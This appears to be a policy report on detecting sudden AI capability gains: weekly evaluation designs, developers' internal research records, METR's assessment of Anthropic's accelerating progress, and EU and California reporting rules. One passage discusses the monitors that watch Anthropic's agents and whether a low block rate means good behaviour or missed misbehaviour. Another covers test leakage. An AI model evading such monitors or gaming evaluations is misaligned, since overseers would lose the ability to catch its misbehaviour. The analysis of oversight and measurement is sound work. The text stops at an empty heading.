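METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that a model always passes can't reveal an improvement, so the test set should consist of tasks that the current model sometimes passes and others slightly beyond its reach.

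Suppose a company runs 40 such tasks six times each, and the current model passes half of the 240 runs. Random variation gives the score a standard error of at most 3.2 percentage points. If the company tests a checkpoint every week and knows the baseline precisely, three possible alarm rules would work roughly like this:

| Rule for starting a full evaluation | False alarms per year | Chance of catching a 10-point rise at the first checkpoint |
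|---|---|---|
| Score is 2 standard errors above the baseline | 1.2 | 87% |
| Score is 3 standard errors above the baseline | 0.07 | 54% |
| Score is 2 standard errors above the baseline, and again in an immediate repeat | 0.03 | 75% |

Repeating the small test is clearly better than demanding a bigger rise. It produces fewer false alarms and catches more real gains, though it requires about one unnecessary repeat a year. A gain missed at the first checkpoint may still show up at the next.

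The company should compare each checkpoint with the model from the last full evaluation. If it always used the previous week's checkpoint instead, steady gains of one point a week would rarely set off the alarm, even though they would add up to 26 points in half a year.

Weekly testing would require about 12,500 runs a year, roughly as many as 12 METR evaluations. Most of the work would be automatic, because staff would repeat the slow parts, such as choosing a scaffold and reviewing suspicious runs, only after an alarm. If each run cost $168, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, testing would cost about $40,000 per checkpoint and $2.1 million a year. Shorter tasks would cost much less. Even $2.1 million a year is trivial for a company like Anthropic, which spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute, but it would be a serious expense for a small outside tester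 covering several companies.

Replacing tests that have become too easy may be harder than paying for the runs. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and two models then solved it the first time AISI tested them. Since both succeed every time, their success rates can't show further improvement. The small set would need new tasks regularly, with enough overlap between old and new versions to keep the scores comparable.

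The small set would also miss some jumps. Forty programming tasks may not reveal that a model has become much better at biology. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may be unable to follow instructions, so the company would have to give each checkpoint the same short round of post-training before the test. The test would detect an improvement in tools only if the company updated the test's scaffold when it updated the one in its products.

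Using the same tasks every week makes leakage much more likely. Researchers may start choosing training methods that improve the score, even if the tasks never enter the training data. The company should keep a second set of tasks away from the people who train the models and use it only in full evaluations. If the score rises on the small weekly set but not on the reserved set, leakage is a more likely explanation than a jump in capability.

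## What developers' own research records reveal

Even weekly tests can detect a gain only after a developer has built the better model. The developer's research records may give an earlier sign. People, and now AI agents, develop new training methods by suggesting ideas, writing code and running experiments. If agents start doing much more of this work, or doing it much better, the developer may find better methods within a few months on the same chips.

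Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how quickly an AI company is developing models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. Models went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. But these scores don't measure how much faster Anthropic now develops models, so the company argues that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

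Like research spending, though, research activity can rise without leading to any discovery.

### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate their compute. It also gave its own values for these measures.

Anthropic grades research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. At level AL3, Claude collaborates with a person. At AL4 it leads, completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. AL5 is full autonomy. Anthropic weights each task by human working time, and Claude supplies some of the ratings, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개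 공개* (2026), adds that more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

Claude's measured share of the work depends heavily on whether tasks are weighted by how long they would take a person. If Claude leads 90 fixes that would each take a person ten minutes, and a person leads one project that takes 45 hours, Claude leads 99 percent of the tasks but only 25 percent of the work measured in hours.

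A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is a big change in how Anthropic works, but it may exaggerate the change in what Claude can do. Nearly two-thirds of the work is now at AL3, just below the threshold, so a slightly better model or a more convenient tool could push much of it over at once and make the figure jump. The figure could also change if Anthropic used a different version of Claude to do the rating.

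The second measurement covers the monitors that watch Anthropic's agents. In August, the monitors checked every agent action and blocked one in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week. The low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss things. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known misbehaviour. These figures are little help in judging whether capability has jumped. But about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most popular internal platform, and a complete log of their actions would be a very good record of how much labour they supply.

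For the third, Anthropic classified its compute by purpose during one week, July 13 to 20. Safety research received 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development, and 12 percent of the compute used for the AI-led part of that work. One week is a poor baseline, since a single large training run could start or finish in it. For detecting a software gain, a monthly figure for the share of compute that goes to experiments with new training methods would be more useful than the safety share.

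OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example of what allocation records can show. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved work on the model into more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by about 2 percent, so an inspector who saw only the total would have missed a major change in OpenAI's research.

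### How much work OpenAI's agents finish

That report appeared on September 6, and OpenAI published a follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on November 18. The follow-up has more direct evidence on whether agents succeed at the work researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

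OpenAI explained the method in September. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and the analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. If agents fail more often on those tasks, the published success rates are too high. The task lengths are estimates, because nobody timed a person doing the same work.

Coding agents' success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The trend in overall success is therefore harder to interpret, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and agents didn't improve at either, an increase in monitoring from 20 to 40 percent of the total would raise overall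 success from 36 to 47 percent.

A change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole doubling, because that would take a very large shift. But as researchers learn which tasks agents do well, they will give agents more of them. An auditor with the logs could correct for this by calculating what October's success rates would have been with March's mix.

Use of the agents has grown even faster than their success. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. OpenAI calculates these amounts from the prices it charges customers, so switching to a more expensive model would raise them even if the agents did the same work. Running time is a better measure of labour, and it grew more slowly. In August, OpenAI's research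 organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which divides an AI company's work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Between January and August, agents did more of everything, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had many more chips.

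Researchers now post less often in a main internal channel for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. These records are among the more convincing signs because nobody designed them to impress outsiders. They suggest that agents have removed a real obstacle to running experiments, but not that the company has good research ideas.

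### Staff surveys and lines of code

Developers have also asked their employees how useful AI is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey was little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had already shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

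That mistake would be trivial in a survey of a thousand people, but in a survey of 20, one answer accounts for five percentage points. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. If a survey's only question is whether a model could replace a researcher, every respondent can truthfully answer no even as the model goes from saving them an hour a week to doubling their output. METR recommended finer answer options, a bigger sample, and evidence that would change earlier.

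Even accurate survey answers about productivity would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its staff about four times as productive, and estimated that overall progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure and disputes the conversion. Its author guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and believes the AI Futures Project's model would require about eight times. With estimates of the necessary gain ranging from fivefold to fortyfold, surveys cannot show whether progress has doubled.

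The amount of code engineers ship is easier to measure than their productivity. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code going into production. But agents can produce a lot of unneeded code, and a good simplification may shorten a program.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted AI tools. Hiring more productive people therefore doesn't fully explain the increase. They also found a new bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

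A simple formula shows why faster coding need not mean equally fast research. If coding takes up a fraction p of the time needed for a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double its speed. The rest of the time goes into choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to run and deciding what the results mean. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says compute may also become a tighter limit. This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because agents now speed up more than coding. They also fix broken experiments and watch training runs, so the share of the work they accelerate has grown.

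### Whether AI can find better methods

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could still speed up research by choosing them well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every test, writes the code and runs the experiments on one H100, with a budget of 40 chip-hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions.

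The researchers then measured how much experimental compute the model and the best expert attempt each needed to reach a given score on each task, and divided the expert's amount by the model's. If the expert used 40 hours of compute and the model used 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

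The efficiency figure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since, which, taken alone, suggests a trend break in AI's ability to do research. But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', shows no significant break and has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both measures come from the same runs, but they can differ because progress usually slows towards the end of a run. If the expert's score hardly rises in the last 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner.

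AI has done much worse at open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering, but the paper's own authors rejected both results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers people later published. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions a field would take, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap.

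These results are compatible with TasteVal's because the studies required different things of the models. In TasteVal, a model can do well by combining and tuning existing methods, and it gets a clear score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the research literature.

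None of the experts' submissions contained an invention either, so the lack of one can't fairly be attributed to the models alone. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to produce one.

For now, AI seems more likely to speed up the steady flow of small improvements than to produce a breakthrough like the Transformer. Those improvements could still produce a large software gain, because their effects multiply. That gain would be hard to spot in a company's records, because no single experiment would stand out.

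AI may already be contributing research ideas. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had unusually low pretraining loss. However, "helped" could describe a large or small contribution, and the same researchers complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop".

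### Which records an outsider could check

An auditor with access to the company could check part of each record:

| Record | What an auditor could check | What depends on the developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | Total chip-hours, and the purpose of a random sample of jobs | Where "safety" ends and "capabilities" begins |
| Agent use | Running time and tokens in the system logs | Whether the work was useful |
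| Share of research led by AI | Ratings of a sample of tasks, using another company's model | The list of tasks and the hours assigned to each |
| Agents' success rate | Outcomes of a sample of tasks | How long a person would have taken |
| Code output | Every change and who or what wrote it | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Staff surveys | The questions, the number of people asked and the raw answers | Whether employees can judge their own productivity |

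Compute allocation is the easiest of these to verify, because the total has to agree with the number of chips and the electricity they use. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor who independently classified 1,000 randomly chosen chip-hours could confirm a 6 percent share for safety research to within about 1.5 percentage points. The auditor would need the company's definitions first, since a broad definition of safety research could easily double the share.

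The most informative records about a software gain are harder to verify. Anyone can count an agent's hours, but only someone who understands the research can tell whether an idea mattered and whether it came from a person or from AI. The only published evidence on these two questions comes from interviews with staff, which rely entirely on the developer's word.

Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators, who are meant to monitor measurements like these. They could draw the random samples themselves and, soon after an idea succeeded, ask researchers where it came from, before anyone had a reason to make the account neater than it was.

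## An independent assessment from inside a developer

In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its assessment is the best test so far of whether an auditor can detect a software gain and identify the cause. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's contribution to the research explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders can partly check the first conclusion but not the second, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

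Anthropic's hardware was not fixed during this period. The company's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year (You), so better models alone would be little evidence of a jump caused by software. METR had to show that the models were improving faster than before, and that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason.

### METR's access

According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 and included interviews with around 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

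METR saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used for each, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. It also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, records of staff numbers, and employee surveys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented".

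Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as employee-like. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied at least partly on scores that Anthropic supplied, and any mistake in those scores would carry over into METR's estimate.

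### The change in pace

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The pace in METR's comparison period was already fast. That period begins close to April 2024, when Epoch AI's public index started to rise almost twice as fast as before, so the new doubling probably comes on top of that earlier speedup.

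The confidence interval covers random error in a single version of the analysis. When METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

Pooling models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the pooled figure a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. The pooled figure would also be lower if Anthropic had found better methods and its competitors hadn't.

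Unreleased models strengthen the case considerably. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then resumed rising at the old rate. The internal models make that hard to believe. Including the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A mixture of the two remains possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. METR's trend line rises 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15 points a year, and 1.63 times that is about 25. Over the six months after Mythos Preview, the two accounts differ by only two points, about the size of the random error in a typical score on Epoch AI's index.

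METR's overall judgement that the pace has roughly doubled draws on the redacted evidence as well as the index. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic may have sped up less on work that is harder to score.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which fits that conclusion. The loss figures he released also offer a rough check on the change in pace. Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen about twice as fast since April 2026 as it did before, although capability does not necessarily rise in proportion.

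### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if it observes or expects a doubled pace of progress and automated research is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the version in force since July compares the pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

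An earlier version of the policy described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either doubling the rate at which capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. These thresholds are very different because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and some progress comes from bigger training runs.

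In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5. The next day, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have already been crossed. She works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

In an amended filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. But the announcement is not a second measurement of the current pace. Outsiders would also find it even harder to check than an observed doubling, since they would need the company's forecasts.

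### The August risk report

Anthropic had already reported signs of acceleration in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a public risk report in which the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The company also revealed Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release.

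In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but said it had "not yet" reached a doubling. METR also received a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

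METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because, if the best estimate was 1.97, the public statement was accurate but most readers would have imagined a lower number. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. A company with duties that begin at 2 has an obvious reason to emphasise that it is still below 2.

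METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this in November, almost four months after the date the report covered.

Other public figures were also less informative than the private estimate. Mowshowitz notes that in late September, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That figure was consistent with the private estimate of just below 2, but a reader could easily have taken 1.5 as the likely value.

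### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls the estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

The 80 percent applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI contributes 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 38 percent of Anthropic's current progress.

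Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is under half. He accepts that AI has made researchers more productive, but expects Anthropic to have responded by giving them more chips for experiments. Ruling out training compute does not rule out R&D compute. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

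L is research labour, including work done by AI, and R is R&D compute. If AI doubles L with no extra chips, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If Anthropic also doubles R, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, which doubles the pace overall.

The formula also explains why a company would want to double R. The benefit of one more chip is proportional to (L ÷ R)^0.55, so when L doubles, each extra chip becomes 1.46 times as valuable. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until R has doubled too.

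Tadepalli then divides the credit according to the exponents, 55 percent to AI and 45 percent to compute. Applied to METR's 80 percent, this gives AI 44 percent of the acceleration and R&D compute 36 percent. The table applies both accounts to the 1.9-fold estimate:

| Part of the current pace | METR's guess | Tadepalli's split |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Extra R&D compute | Not separated | 0.32 |
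| Other causes | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.90 | 1.90 |

Some of METR's interviews support him. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his article, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" to see which ones work, which normally takes more chips than testing one.

The assumption that chips cost the same as before is weaker. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each further chip may be harder to spare. According to Barlark, AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold each time R&D compute doubles. The formula gives the same result, since a company facing that cost would respond to a doubling of labour with only about 23 percent more compute. But the 80 percent is AI's share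 of what AI and compute achieved together. If other causes still explain a fifth of the acceleration, AI's share of the whole is about 64 percent.

Labour might also deserve more weight. If the split between labour and compute were 90–10 instead of 55–45, AI would account for 72 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that AI companies spend more on R&D compute than on research staff, which would be odd if compute contributed so little.

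A bigger difficulty is that he infers the extra compute from what Anthropic had reason to do. Nobody has published how much R&D compute the company actually used over the period. Anthropic's spending was already growing very quickly, and the earlier pace of progress already reflects that growth, so his argument works only if R&D compute grew faster than before. You's fourfold figure doesn't show whether it did, because it covers all uses of compute and describes an average trend since 2023.

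METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Suppose Anthropic added the chips only because AI had given researchers so many more ideas to test. Without AI, Anthropic would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the full 80 percent. But much of the acceleration would also disappear without the extra chips. Both statements can be true, which is hard to see when the credit is split into percentages that are supposed to add up to 100.

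The dispute may make little difference to Anthropic's threshold, because the policy's test is whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and 44 percent could well qualify. It matters more for regulation. Tadepalli argues that his result favours limits on R&D compute. In his example, holding R&D compute at its old trend would reduce the speed-up from twofold to 1.46-fold, even if AI continued to double the researchers' productivity.

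### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra approaches the question from the other direction. If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, how much must it be speeding up the researchers?

Overall progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If each normally contributes half and only the methods improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

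Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra treats them as equally important, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour when compute follows its old trend. Labour therefore has to speed up four- to ninefold for methods to improve two to three times as fast.

She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy improvements and need still more help to keep up the new pace. Her rough estimate for today is tenfold, though she thinks it could be much more or less.

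A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher can think, read, code and do everything else ten times as fast, which Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure, though staff surveys are a poor way to measure productivity.

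This calculation shows why Anthropic had to clarify its threshold. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would make methods improve only 1.4 times as fast. If methods contribute half of all progress, the overall pace would rise by about 21 percent, far short of a doubling.

Her result also depends on the claim that Tadepalli disputes. If R&D compute rose in step with labour, labour would need to speed up only two- to threefold at the start, instead of four- to ninefold. The same doubling of overall progress could therefore come from moderately useful AI with many more chips for experiments, or from extremely useful AI with no unusual growth in chips.

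In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, and superintelligence arrives within a year. If the acceleration instead depends on Anthropic adding R&D compute ever faster, the supply of chips could slow it down. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

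### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR kept the right to tell readers when this had happened and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

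Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. In October it gave a similar reason for not publishing all its safety evidence, saying that some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The reason is credible, because evidence that a particular training method caused a big gain would be useful to every competitor. But outsiders need compute and training records to find the cause of a software gain.

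The public can look at the scores on METR's graph and try other trend lines, as dprkay did. It can also see that the estimate falls when METR pools all developers, and compare METR's conclusions with Anthropic's later figures on loss and training compute. But it cannot tell whether Anthropic chose and ran its internal benchmarks well, why METR settled on 80 percent, or whether METR had already allowed for growth in R&D compute.

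METR's conclusions still have some value despite the redactions, because METR had no stake in finding an acceleration and several people on its side saw the full evidence. But METR and Anthropic researchers both found much of that evidence ambiguous, so other experts might well reach a different figure for AI's share. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let the government see the full report.

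### Disclosures that would settle the attribution

The most useful disclosure would be Anthropic's monthly R&D compute since March 2024, reported separately from the compute used for training and for serving customers. Anthropic's published snapshot covers only one week. To protect its secrets, the company could publish an index, with March 2024 set to 100, instead of the number of chips.

Outsiders could then compare R&D compute with its earlier trend. If software progress has doubled, Tadepalli's formula would give these results:

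| R&D compute compared with its old trend | Share of the doubling explained by extra compute |
|---|---|
| The same | 0% |
| 1.5 times as much | 26% |
| 2 times as much | 45% |
| 3 times as much | 71% |

If R&D compute were on its old trend, Tadepalli's objection would fail. If it were three times what the trend predicted, METR's 80 percent would be hard to defend, unless AI was the reason Anthropic added the chips. Internal budget documents could show why managers approved the increase. Monthly figures for research staff would let outsiders rule out unusually fast hiring.

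The exponents in the formula are also uncertain. They can't be found in any company's accounts, but experiments might reveal them. An experiment could randomly assign researchers different AI models and amounts of compute to work on the same problem, to show how much the models and compute each contribute and whether one can replace the other.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the AI half of this experiment. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment prevented more skilled people from choosing the better model, a problem that is unavoidable with surveys and usage logs.

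The pilot compares two AI models, so the 1.8 figure doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Speeding up a script is a narrow task with a clear score that doesn't involve choosing a research question. An auditor inside Anthropic could run a larger version on real research problems, with some teams limited to an older model and others to their previous compute budget. This would slow down part of Anthropic's research for several weeks.

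## What developers must report, and whether a software gain triggers it

METR saw Anthropic's records because the company allowed it to. Governments can instead require developers to report, as the European Union and California already do. But most of their rules depend on how much compute a developer used to train a model or when the developer releases it, so a company can make its models much more capable without having to tell anyone.

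### The European Union

Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the total before pretraining starts. The Commission may therefore hear of a model months before anyone can test it.

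The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. It doesn't have to describe the training method or the model's capabilities. A developer must provide evidence about capabilities only if it argues that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties.

Under the guidelines, a developer does not have to notify the Commission of a model that matches the most advanced ones but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The model would still legally count as having systemic risk, and its developer would have to assess that risk. But the Commission would have to discover the model on its own or hear about it from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

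The Commission also has a rule about modified models, but it applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. People often leave out this limit and say that a model becomes new once further training exceeds a third of its original compute. If the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the developer adds. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, gives the same interpretation.

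The one-third compute threshold is high even for other companies. DeepSeek made R1-Zero much better at mathematics than its base model using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Another company could have done the same to that base model without becoming legally responsible for the result.

The rule gives odd results when the original developer keeps its compute secret. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and another company uses 10^25 FLOP to train it further. That is 5 percent of the original compute, far below the threshold of 6.7 × 10^25. But if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. The company's additional training exceeds this lower threshold, so it becomes responsible for the modified model.

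Software gains do trigger some EU duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep their documentation of the training process up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI).

Under the Code, a developer must give the AI Office a report on a model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model. The developer must update the report if it has good reason to think its argument for accepting those risks no longer holds. Measure 7.6 lists further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute as examples of changes that could undermine the argument. The developer must complete the update before releasing such a change, and the AI Office should receive it within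 five business days. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions.

This is the best rule now in force for revealing a software gain, because it covers gains from training, tools and longer thinking. Its main weakness is that the developer judges whether a change is material.

The AI Office can now check that judgement. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

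### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (section 22757.12(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code). Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Under subdivision (a)(6), each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts. One company could count a rise in test scores, while another could count only changes to the weights and ignore new tools.

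Subdivision (d) covers models that developers use internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers don't have to reassess the risk each time a model improves, so a summary could easily leave out a recent gain.

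All of this applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so developers do not have to report anything under it yet. Governor Hochul's agreement with legislators brought its rules close to California's, and the act will probably treat software gains in much the same way. Developers will also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but a capability gain without harm or loss of control does not count as an incident.

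### The White House Accord

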